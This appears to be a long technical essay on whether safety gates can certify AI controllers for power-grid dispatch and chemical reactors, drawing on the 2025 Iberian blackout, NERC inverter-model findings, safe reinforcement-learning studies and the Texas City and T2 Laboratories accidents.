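Unlike a fighter jet, whose maker knows what is in it, a power grid joins thousands of machines that belong to many companies, and a fault in one can affect the others within seconds. Operators have to keep both frequency and voltage within limits. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid and follows a short equation, so a gate can do a lot to protect it. Voltage differs from place to place and depends on equipment whose settings the operator may not know. The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025 began with a voltage problem, although the official security checks had found nothing wrong that morning.

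### Frequency and the swing equation

In Europe the current alternates at 50 cycles a second, and the heavy rotors of conventional power stations turn in step with it. The wires store almost no energy, so when generation falls short of demand, the rotors' kinetic energy makes up the difference and they slow down together.

The kinetic energy E of the rotors grows with the square of the frequency f, so it changes at a rate of (2E/f) × df/dt. That rate must equal generation minus demand. Rearranging gives the swing equation for the grid as a whole:

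df/dt = f × (generation − demand) / 2E.

If a 50 Hz grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotors loses 1.8 GW of generation, its frequency falls at 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 120) = 0.375 Hz per second. If the lower limit is 49.2 Hz, the frequency reaches it in about 2.1 seconds unless something responds. No human operator can act in that time, so the response has to be automatic and already in place.

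Solar panels and batteries make this harder. They connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, and add no rotor energy. With half the rotor energy, the same loss would drop frequency to the floor in about 1.1 seconds. But a battery can raise its output much faster than a gas turbine.

### A reserve requirement for each decision

Suppose an AI handles dispatch, which means deciding every few minutes which power stations run and how much each produces. Its decisions can't stop a power station from failing, but they affect how much harm a failure would cause, because they change the energy stored in the generators' rotors, the size of the largest plant running and the amount of fast response standing by.

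Let L be the largest loss, and let the response grow at r gigawatts per second until it has replaced L. That takes L/r seconds, and the average shortfall in the meantime is L/2. By the swing equation, frequency then falls by about fL²/(4Er) in total. To keep the fall within D hertz, the gate requires

E × r ≥ fL² / 4D.

With a loss of 1.8 GW and a permitted fall of 0.8 Hz, the right-hand side is about 50.6. A grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds in its rotors therefore needs a response that grows by 0.42 GW per second and replaces the whole loss in 4.3 seconds. The gate can run this test on every dispatch the AI proposes:

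| Proposed dispatch | Rotor energy (GW-seconds) | Largest loss (GW) | Response needed (GW per second) | Response available | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix | 120 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Passes |
| Solar replaces some gas | 90 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.45 | Blocks |
| The same, largest plant turned down | 90 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.45 | Passes |

The AI might propose the second dispatch because solar power is cheap. The gate could block it, demand more batteries or turn it into the third dispatch. Turning down the largest plant helps a lot because the formula squares the loss. The rotor energy figure has to exclude the failed plant's rotor.

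This test covers one failure. After that failure, the response is in use, and there is no reserve for a second one until the AI has started other plants to take over. The guarantee continues indefinitely only if the AI can always restore the reserve within a set time, say 30 minutes, and no other large loss happens in the meantime.

### Securing the grid against its largest single loss

Operators already plan with a disturbance bound of this kind. The N-1 rule requires a grid with N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them, such as a power station, line or transformer. This keeps the number of simulations manageable, because a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures but 499,500 possible pairs of failures.

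The rule also looks prudent if failures are independent. Suppose two large plants each fail at random five times a year, and operators need half an hour to restore the reserve. The two plants would fail within half an hour of each other only about once in 350 years.

Real failures can share a cause. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England, and an offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired power station and many small generators disconnected. National Grid ESO, then Britain's system operator, reported that September that the losses came to almost 1.9 GW, while it was holding enough frequency response to cover a loss of about 1 GW. Frequency dropped to 48.8 Hz, and automatic relays cut off some demand. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, reports that over a million customers lost power for nearly an hour.

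The small generators disconnected because their protection relays wrongly detected the disturbance as a local fault. A list of single components misses failures in which one event triggers the same reaction in hundreds of machines. A larger one occurred on 24 July 2021, when a wildfire led to a brief split in the European grid and an estimated 3.8 GW of small and medium generation disconnected itself in Spain and Portugal, according to New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July*.

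The grid's fallback action is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. It worked in 2019, but it can fail when part of a grid breaks away with far too little generation of its own. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes such a case. An overloaded line disconnected, the area's two other links tripped, and load shedding couldn't stop the frequency from collapsing. The swing equation explains why this is hard to prevent. If an isolated area has 3 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its rotors and is short 0.5 GW of generation, frequency falls by about 4.2 Hz per second and passes 49.2 Hz in a fifth of a second.

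### Learned controllers that come with a proof

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, built the safety argument into the learned controller. They trained neural networks to decide how much power inverters should add or withdraw when frequency deviates from its nominal value, and restricted the networks so that the output always opposes the deviation and grows with it.

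That restriction is enough to prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never rises. If ω is the frequency deviation at one point of the grid and u(ω) is the power the controller withdraws there, the controller changes this energy at a rate of −ω × u(ω). Both factors are positive when frequency is too high and negative when it is too low, so the controller reduces the energy whatever else it has learned. In simulations of sudden load changes on a standard 10-generator, 39-node model of the New England grid, the learned controllers outperformed the best conventional response, which is proportional to the deviation.

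*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar approach to the local networks that deliver power to homes. After simulated disturbances, its controller always stabilised the voltage, and it responded in about a third less time than a widely used linear rule, with over 30% lower control cost. Standard reinforcement learning, without the restriction, often failed to stabilise the voltage.

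These proofs guarantee that the modelled grid settles, but a gate has to guarantee that the grid never crosses a limit on the way. Frequency could dip to 49 Hz, trigger load shedding and still settle. The proofs also assume that the inverters follow the network's commands, but a battery stops doing so when it runs flat.

The SAGEflex project at Oxford, part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, works on far more devices, each much smaller. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and household batteries within a decade, and shifting when they draw power could replace several large power stations. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that computing and communication limits rule out controlling them all from one centre. The project therefore uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many local controllers learn to coordinate. The team is building test problems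 of increasing size and a software platform, which it will then extend to support the gatekeeper workflow.

By 2026 the team had produced GradMAP, a method for coordinating large populations of devices while accounting for network constraints and uncertainty. Zhou and Morstyn had also shown how data centres could help steady frequency by using reinforcement learning to cap the power of their AI chips from moment to moment. Accounting for a constraint in training doesn't prove that the controller will respect it, so the project's gatekeeper still matters.

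When a gate refuses a flexible device's proposal, the device can fall back to stopping. One car that stops charging does no harm to the grid, but many stopping at once could. Half a million cars charging at 7 kilowatts draw 3.5 GW, so if a gate refused all their proposals at once and switched them off, the disturbance would be almost twice as large as the 1.8 GW loss in the example. The fallback would have to be staggered, and the gate would need to count how many devices were using it.

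AI has little direct control of real grids so far. Grid companies use machine learning for forecasts, but people or conventional programs decide how to act on them. According to PSAL Oxford, the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators and the companies that pool flexible devices from adopting multi-agent learning. Older automatic equipment, such as voltage regulators and protection relays, still provides most of the fast control, and control-room operators do much of the slower work by hand.

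### Inverter models that don't match the inverters

A gate that simulates the grid needs a model of how each plant will react to a disturbance. Physics largely determines how a conventional generator reacts, but a solar farm's reaction depends on software settings, including the voltage at which its inverters disconnect.

NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids, has found that planners' models get these reactions badly wrong. *Essential Actions to Industry* (May 2025), a Level 3 NERC alert, concerns major events since 2016 in which grids unexpectedly lost more than 15,000 MW of generation. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards.

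The 15,000 MW is a total over many events. An aggregated report from the previous month (NERC, 2025) counts ten large disturbances, an average of about 1,500 MW each. Many grids could cover a loss of that size if their operators expected it, but a gate that based its largest assumed loss on a list of power stations would not include it.

The aggregated report also shows where some of the error comes from. NERC asked the owners of solar farms, wind farms and batteries for the settings installed at their sites, then compared the data for 150 plants with the models that planners use for whole interconnected grids. The comparison covered whether a plant responds to frequency, how strongly it responds (its droop), how large a deviation it ignores (its deadband), and the voltages at which it switches into a mode for riding through disturbances.

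| Setting | Field settings that matched the grid-wide model |
|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% |
| Droop when frequency is high | 30% |
| Droop when frequency is low | 46% |
| Deadband below 60 Hz | 35% |
| Deadband above 60 Hz | 33% |
| Low-voltage ride-through threshold | 27% |
| High-voltage ride-through threshold | 37% |

The models matched one another more often than they matched the equipment. For the high-voltage threshold, the model values that owners entered in NERC's form matched their model files in 95% of cases, but the field settings matched those files in only 52%. Checking one model against another would therefore have revealed few discrepancies.

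These percentages don't show how large the mismatches were, and some may be harmless. Owners reported the field settings, often with help from manufacturers because the owners didn't have the information. Still, there is direct evidence that the errors matter. *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, by NERC engineer Shattuck, discusses a 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, that involved about 1,700 MW of inverter-based plants. None of the models could recreate how its plant had behaved, not even the electromagnetic transient models, which are the most detailed kind in common use.

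Part of the problem would be easy to fix. NERC found that owners had set about 66% of protection settings more cautiously than the inverters required, so plants disconnect in disturbances their hardware could survive. Keeping the models correct afterwards may be harder. In its May alert, NERC asks owners to make sure that firmware updates don't reset controls to factory defaults. Five manufacturers account for 83% of the capacity in the survey, so a single faulty update could change the behaviour of a large part of the fleet and leave its models out of date.

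### How damping an oscillation raised the voltage in Spain

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, calls it the first blackout in Europe driven by excessive voltage.

Reactive power describes the energy in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between the source and the electric and magnetic fields around the equipment without doing any work. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. A local surplus raises the voltage, and a local shortage lowers it.

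Transmission lines both produce and absorb reactive power. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the amount a line produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. If a line produces 100 units and absorbs 100, halving the current cuts the absorption to 25 and leaves a surplus of 75. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

That morning wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation. From 12:03 to 12:08 power on the Iberian grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz, which Bialek attributes to faulty controls at a solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22 it oscillated at about 0.2 Hz, in a pattern long known to engineers in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe.

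The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol. They cut Spain's exports to France and reconnected lines within Spain, ten of them at 400 kilovolts by Bialek's count. Both steps reduced the current per line. They damped the oscillations, as intended, but also raised the voltage. The oscillations had briefly pulled the voltage down, so Spain's operators had meanwhile switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E stresses that the voltage was still within its operating range afterwards.

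EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical. It counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control during the morning, and suggests that operators can make such changes faster than their analysis software can assess them. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored this review, and Spain's regulator has since opened proceedings against both the grid operator and power companies, so neither side's account is impartial. The two accounts agree on the protocol's side effect. The protocol was a sound fallback for oscillations, but nobody had checked how it would affect voltage under that day's conditions.

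### The cascade

The events that followed took about 90 seconds. The times and quantities below come mostly from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units reduce or lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
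| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each loss of generation raised the voltage, which caused further losses. Spanish rules had most renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If plants absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW they generate, a cut of 500 MW removes 100 units of absorption just when the grid needs more. With fewer plants generating, the lines also carried less current, which added to the surplus of reactive power.

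Whether a loop like this dies out or keeps growing depends on its gain. Suppose that every 100 MW lost raises the voltage by half a kilovolt, and that every extra kilovolt disconnects another 150 MW. An initial loss of 100 MW then leads to 75 MW more, then 56, and the total settles at 400 MW. If every extra kilovolt disconnects 250 MW instead, the losses go 100, 125, 156 and keep growing until little generation is left. To tell these cases apart, a gate needs the voltages at which the plants disconnect. NERC found this kind of setting wrong in most American models. Some settings in Spain were also unexpected, and Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections there broke the applicable requirements.

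Many small solar units disconnected while the transmission voltage was still acceptable. The transformers between these units and the transmission grid adjust their ratios to keep the local voltage steady, but only after a delay, so a rapid rise on the transmission grid also raises the voltage at the units. For example, a house that receives 243 volts when the transmission grid is at 400 kilovolts would receive 254 volts if the grid rose to 418 kilovolts before any transformer adjusted. An inverter that disconnects at 253 volts, 10% above the standard 230, would switch off, although 418 kilovolts is within even the stricter European limit of 420.

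The Granada transformer shows a similar gap between voltage levels. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the transmission voltage was 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer tripped, so the excess voltage must have been on the lower-voltage side, where the relay was measuring.

There is less evidence about rooftop solar. Data from two inverter manufacturers show that many small units tripped as the transmission voltage rose, but Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that the panel could not investigate this in depth. Local network operators had no real-time data on these units, so a gate couldn't have had any either.

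Falling frequency then triggered load shedding, as designed, but this made things worse. Engineers had designed load shedding for a shortage of generation. Here, it disconnected customers' equipment that had been absorbing reactive power and further reduced the current in the lines. Agora Energiewende and Bialek both conclude that this pushed the voltage up. The panel's simulations show that Iberia would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia.

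### Why the official checks found nothing wrong

A gate that used the operators' criteria would have approved the state of the Spanish grid that morning. According to Digital Substation, all the operators' coordination calculations found the system secure under the N-1 rule. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Its calculations also assumed that generators would meet their obligations, but several conventional plants did not supply the expected voltage control.

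The voltage limits gave little protection. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A grid at 434 kilovolts was therefore within its limits, but a rise of about one kilovolt could have taken it to the point where some generators were allowed to disconnect. The invariant set, if anyone had computed it, would have been much smaller than the permitted range.

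Even in the blackout itself, the high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation on the European incident scale. gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, includes the report's classification of the incident. The voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria either.

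More automation might have prevented the collapse. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch the rest by hand, which took too long. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive margins could have stopped the cascade. A fast automatic controller, with or without AI, could have connected idle reactors within seconds. The panel recommends automating the reactors.

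Correcting the models is difficult because part of the record is missing. The panel's 49 experts worked for ten months, but WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes their admission that they couldn't identify the cause of some early generator trips, because the owners had no fault recordings.

### What a gate could certify on a grid

Frequency is the grid quantity closest to being certifiable. Sensors measure it accurately, and the swing equation is ordinary mechanics. Operators already do calculations like the reserve test above, so putting one between an AI and the dispatch system would take no new science. The weak point is the disturbance bound. An operator can widen it to include small generators that might disconnect along with a large plant, but with the same rotor energy, covering a loss of 1.9 GW instead of 1 GW takes 3.6 times the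 response rate. Whatever bound the operator chooses, a larger loss is physically possible. The operator can therefore guarantee only that frequency will stay above the floor until losses exceed a stated size or arrive faster than the reserve can recover. Grids have had such losses more than once in the past decade.

Whether a voltage model is good enough depends on how well the operator knows the equipment. On a factory site or a small local network, one company can record and test every device, so a gate could rely on a model of all of them. The operator of a national grid doesn't have that knowledge and would need a safety margin to compensate. If Spain kept its grid below 420 kilovolts and every generator had been shown to stay connected up to 440, the 20-kilovolt margin would allow for a good deal of model error. Portugal already used the 420 limit and required its renewable plants to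 help control voltage, and it lost no generators until Spain's cascade was well under way. That is encouraging, although Portugal's grid is smaller and faced a different situation that day.

Portugal lost power anyway because it shares a grid with Spain. Even if a gate on the Portuguese system had approved only safe actions, the country could still have had a blackout. The main obstacle to certifying the stability of a whole grid is that the proof would have to cover neighbouring countries, millions of rooftop units that no operator can see, and inverter software that its makers can change remotely. Grids now rely more on software, and Bialek points out that software, unlike physics, can fail.

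Some of the problem is bad record-keeping, which regulators could correct. UKERC argues that a grid dominated by renewable energy can run safely if the engineering is right, and the British grid has already run for half an hour on 98.8% zero-carbon generation. But better records would not have been enough at Odessa, where even the detailed models failed, and Bialek says that engineers still don't understand many of the oscillations that inverters cause. Until they do, nobody can justify a disturbance bound for a whole grid.

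An operator could still give an AI narrower authority, for example to connect and disconnect shunt reactors but not to reroute power or change exports. Engineers know well how a reactor affects nearby voltage, and the gate would only have to stop the AI from switching too many at once.

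## Chemical plants: keeping reactions within recoverable limits

A chemical plant usually has one owner, who can inspect and test every pump and valve, so a gate there would not face the grid's problem of equipment that nobody can see. The physics of heating and cooling a tank is also simple. But many reactions release heat and run faster as they get hotter, so a reactor can reach a temperature at which its cooling can no longer remove heat as fast as the reactions release it. That temperature may be well below the one that would damage the vessel. Another limit is that a model can include only known reactions.

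### When cooling loses to the reaction

Chemists call a reaction that releases heat exothermic. In a well-stirred reactor the temperature T follows a simple balance:

heat capacity × dT/dt = heat released − heat removed.

A jacket of cold water removes heat from a reactor in proportion to the temperature difference between the contents and the water. The heat released by the reaction grows roughly exponentially with temperature, so above some temperature it exceeds what the jacket can remove. The reaction then runs away, because the extra heat speeds it up and it releases still more.

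Suppose a reaction releases 50 kW of heat at 80°C, that figure doubles with every 10°C rise, and cooling at full power removes 1.5 kW for each degree above 30°C.

| Temperature (°C) | Heat released (kW) | Most the cooling can remove (kW) | Balance (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| 85 | 71 | 82.5 | −12 |
| 88 | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| 95 | 141 | 97.5 | +44 |
| 100 | 200 | 105 | +95 |

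Full cooling brings the temperature down if it is below about 88°C, but above that the temperature keeps rising whatever the controller does. The invariant set therefore has to stop at 88°C, even if the vessel can withstand 100°C and its owner might reasonably choose that as the safe limit.

A tonne of organic liquid takes about 2,000 kJ to warm by one degree. If an AI shut off the cooling to such a batch at 80°C, the temperature would pass 88°C, the limit for recovery, after about four minutes. An alarm set at 100°C would sound after about seven minutes, three minutes too late to recover the batch.

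The crossing also changes with cooling conditions. Cooling water at 35°C instead of 30°C lowers it to about 86°C. If scale on the jacket cuts the cooling by a third, to 1 kW per degree, the crossing drops to 80°C, which is the normal operating temperature. A gate therefore has to calculate the crossing for the warmest water and the heaviest scale that its guarantee covers.

### Trips and what their ratings promise

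Chemical plants already supervise their controllers in layers. The ordinary control system holds each quantity near a target and rejects targets outside set limits. Alarms alert an operator when a quantity drifts. If that fails, a safety instrumented system puts the plant into a safe state, for example by closing the feed valves and turning the cooling to full. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, these systems should generally have their own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controller can't also disable the protection.

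A trip is cruder than a gate because it reacts only after a measurement crosses a threshold, regardless of what the controller is about to do. The threshold therefore has to leave time for the response. In the example, if there is no cooling for the first minute after the trip and full cooling from then on, the trip must start by about 85.6°C to keep the temperature below 88°C.

The standard grades trips by safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 trip may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. These figures cover equipment failures, such as a stuck valve, but not errors in choosing the threshold. A SIL 3 trip that turned the cooling to full at 95°C would work at least 999 times in 1,000, but 95°C is too late to save the example batch.

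The figures also apply only if the plant needs the trip no more than about once a year. An AI that kept pushing a reactor towards its limits could make the trip necessary every week. For such cases the standard uses a failure rate per hour, and allows a SIL 2 system up to one dangerous failure per million hours. Over 30 years of continuous running, that rate gives a 23% chance of at least one dangerous failure. A gate in front of the trip would help by blocking most of the actions that lead to a trip.

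### Gates on simulated reactors

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, put such a gate between a learning controller and a simulated 100-litre reactor. Liquid flows through the reactor continuously, and the controller sets the coolant temperature, Tc, anywhere from 285 to 315 kelvin (K). The written limits are a reactor temperature of 345 to 355 K and a concentration c, the amount of unreacted ingredient, of 0 to 1 mole per litre. With their numbers filled in, the heat balance per minute is

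dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209 × k(T) × c + 2.09 × (Tc − T).

The terms describe the incoming feed, the reaction and the jacket. At 355 K the reaction rate k(T) is about 1.42, so the reaction adds 297 × c degrees a minute, while the feed and the coldest coolant together remove 151. The controller can therefore keep the temperature from rising only if the concentration c is below about 0.51. A mixture at 355 K with a concentration of 0.6 is within both written limits, but it will overheat whatever the controller does. A similar calculation at 345 K gives a minimum concentration of about 0.40, below which even the warmest coolant can't stop the reactor from getting too cold. As a result, the invariant set that Bo and colleagues computed spans the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range.

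Twenty copies of the controller were trained to stay inside this set. When tested without a gate, they left it in 8.4% of runs on average, ranging from 0.02% for the best copy to 13.9% for the worst. With the gate, a typical copy stayed inside in all 10,000 runs of 200 steps each.

They then let the feed vary by up to 0.1 moles per litre and 2 K, and shrank the set to account for this. When the gate tested each action against the worst possible variation, all 10,000 runs again stayed inside the set. When it tested only the expected next state, 28 runs left the set. The worst-case check took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for a reactor this simple because the controller acts every six seconds.

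An AI would have a reason to operate near the limit such a gate enforces, because the most profitable steady state that Bo and colleagues found is at 354.98 K, 0.02 K below it. Their controllers settled well away from that point, but a better optimiser might settle closer. The simulated gate also receives the exact concentration, whereas a gate in many real plants would have to estimate it from temperatures and flows.

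Engineers can get a similar guarantee from a barrier function when they have no equations for the reactor and must learn a model from data. Wu, Rincon and Christofides, in *Real-time Machine Learning-Based CLBF-MPC of Nonlinear Systems*, combine two functions of the state x:

W(x) = V(x) + μB(x) + ν.

V is a Lyapunov function, lowest at the desired operating point. B is high inside a region that the engineers have marked unsafe and low outside it. The engineers choose the constants μ and ν so that W exceeds a threshold ρ everywhere in the unsafe region. A neural network predicts how the reactor will respond, and the controller picks actions that lower W or, once it is low enough, keep it low. A reactor that starts with W at or below ρ then never enters the unsafe region. The proof holds for all time if there are no outside disturbances and the network's error stays within a bound that shrinks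 to zero at the operating point.

Their test shows what happens when these conditions fail. The simulated reactor runs at 438 K, and the unsafe region is a small ellipse of states centred 42 K hotter. At the start of the run, the feed flow jumps from 5 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the reaction's rate constant halves. The reactor passed through the unsafe region with the original network, but avoided it with a network that retrained whenever its recent errors grew too large, which happened six times in under four minutes.

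That is a good result for retraining, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and one successful simulation isn't a guarantee. As printed, the run also starts 1.5 units below a steady concentration of 1.22, which would be a negative concentration, so it is a better test of the mathematics than of a reactor.

### Four years of AI on a distillation column

AI has controlled part of a real plant, though with no published proof of this kind. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, worked with the chemical company JSR on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Yokogawa (2022) reports that a reinforcement-learning system ran the difficult part of this column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Ordinary automatic control had never worked on that part, partly because rain and snow changed the temperature too suddenly.

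The AI controlled only two valves. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators had been adjusting them about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The AI learned on a simulator, and for six months operators reviewed its suggestions and manually entered the ones they accepted before it got direct control.

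The main safeguards were separate from the AI model. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutoff equipment stayed in place, and operators could switch the model off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the plant, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

JSR's business there is now ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the system in March 2023 after almost a year of field testing, according to Yokogawa (2023). By 2026 the AI had run the column for more than four years. Sakura reports that the model has had no problems and that the column uses about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa sponsored the article in which he gives these figures, and neither company has an interest in publicising near misses.

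Even four years without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that failures happen less often than about once every 16 months. The column is also an easier case than a reactor, because it is meant to separate chemicals rather than make them react, and it changes slowly enough that people have run it by hand.

Yokogawa now sells AI control as an ordinary feature of its CENTUM control system, in the latest version, on sale since 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Future buyers may not spend six months checking the AI's suggestions by hand, so the limits around it will matter more.

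### Texas City: a tower that seemed nearly empty

A distillation tower can be dangerous if the liquid in it rises too high. On 23 March 2005, an overfilled tower at BP's refinery in Texas City led to explosions and fires that killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident for two years.

The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators restarting a 170-foot tower after maintenance pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Once the liquid rose above that span, the readings were wrong, and they fell as the tower filled.

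| Time | Level on the operators' screen (feet) | True level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 | 8.0 | 140 |
| 13:04 | 7.9 | 158 |

An alarm linked to the transmitter had sounded during the night, when the level first rose, but a separate backup alarm never sounded. The tower had no automatic device to stop the feed. Shortly after 13:14, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, the relief valves opened, and fuel shot out of a vent stack, evaporated and caught fire.

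A gate that relied on the same transmitter would have let the filling continue. Comparing the level with the flow meters, as in the tank example, could have revealed the error hours earlier. At the unit's full feed rate of 45,000 barrels a day, the whole tower would fill in about two hours. The operators' display did not show the flow in and the flow out together.

Poor upkeep made the faults more dangerous. People at the refinery had already reported that the level transmitter was malfunctioning. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there wasn't time before the start-up. A proof that assumes working sensors would no longer have applied at that point, and the software could not have detected this unless someone had connected the maintenance records to it.

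Start-ups are dangerous in general. In 1996 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, reviewed 15 years of operations and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-up as during normal running.

### T2 Laboratories: a reaction missing from the model

On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, most of them at neighbouring businesses. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the US Chemical Safety Board's report, puts the explosion's force as equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT.

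In the first step of the recipe, operators melted sodium metal and reacted it with another ingredient dissolved in a solvent called diglyme. That reaction released a lot of heat at about 177°C, and operators started the cooling water at about 182°C. On the day of the explosion the cooling failed, probably because of a single fault such as a stuck valve or a pipe blocked by scale. Above 199°C the sodium began to react with the diglyme. In the CSB's tests, this second reaction raised the temperature by as much as 1,300°C a minute and burst the test cells.

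The owners probably didn't know this reaction existed. One of them, a chemist, had run about 110 trial batches in a one-litre reactor, but never above 193°C, which was about six degrees too low to reveal it. The patents he worked from didn't mention the hazard, and the CSB searched the literature and found nothing published about it.

A gate built on what T2 knew would have contained an equation for the intended reaction but none for the solvent. Its designers might have calculated how hot a batch would get if the intended reaction finished without cooling, found that the vessel could survive, and certified it. Their proof could have been flawless even though it left out the solvent. With the temperature rising 20 degrees a second, no later correction by the gate would have helped.

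A more cautious gate would have set the limit at 193°C, the hottest temperature anyone had tested. That would have been sensible, but the limit would have been only 11 degrees above the temperature at which cooling began, and the operators had no backup water supply. The fallback therefore needed to work without the cooling system. T2 had sized the reactor's rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure, for normal operation and set it to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. The CSB concluded that a setting of 75 would probably have prevented the disaster. The mixture would then have boiled off during the intended reaction, taking heat and ingredients with it.

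The plant's results had contradicted the model from the beginning. The laboratory reactor needed no cooling, but the first full-scale batch overheated unexpectedly, and so did two of the next nine. This was partly because of the production vessel's size. It held 2,450 gallons, over 9,000 times as much as the laboratory one, and scaling up a vessel that much without changing its shape leaves it with about a twenty-first as much surface per litre to lose heat through. A monitor that compared predictions with measurements would have raised the alarm on batch 1. T2 instead adjusted the recipe and carried on, and later made its batches a third larger without any recorded analysis, before the reactor exploded on batch 175.

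Familiar ingredients can cause the same problem. The CSB's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025) describes tests on the contents of a batch reactor that exploded while making caramel colouring. The contents included sugar, phosphoric acid and water. Chemical Facility Security News (2025) quotes the finding that both the mixture and the sugar alone could undergo a dangerous runaway reaction within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure. Limits set at the edge of that range would have given no protection.

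### Steady running, start-ups and new recipes

A gate is most likely to work on a unit that has run the same recipe for years and stays near its usual operating point. The sensors are within their range, and the owner has records of how much the feed and the weather vary. The heat balance is easy to compute, and the safe limits can be stated as numbers. Drift is a problem because jackets foul and catalysts wear out, but a plant can measure how much heat its cooling removes and recompute the safe set before the margin disappears.

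Even then the cooling itself could fail, and the simulated gates don't allow for that. If the cooling and the feed stopped at the same moment in the reactor of Bo and colleagues, running at its most profitable steady state, the unreacted ingredient could still heat the mixture by another 86 degrees. A certified reactor would need backup cooling, or a design that doesn't depend on cooling. One such design feeds an ingredient in slowly, so it reacts almost as soon as it arrives. If that reactor never held more than 0.05 moles per litre of unreacted ingredient, it could heat up by only about 10 degrees after a complete loss of cooling. The gate would then limit the feed, and its fallback would be to close one valve. That limit on heating is much stronger evidence than a pump's reliability record, as long as tests have shown that nothing else in the vessel reacts within those 10 degrees.

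Start-up and shutdown need separate proofs because levels and temperatures pass through ranges that the steady-state model doesn't describe and some sensors can't read. A gate would need a safe set for each stage, and a proof that each stage ends inside the set for the next. It would also have to cover what people do by hand. At Texas City, operators twice opened a manual valve that day to let pressure out of the tower. Until someone does this work, an AI certified for steady running should hand over to trained people before a planned shutdown. Unnecessary trips also carry risk, because a restart follows each one.

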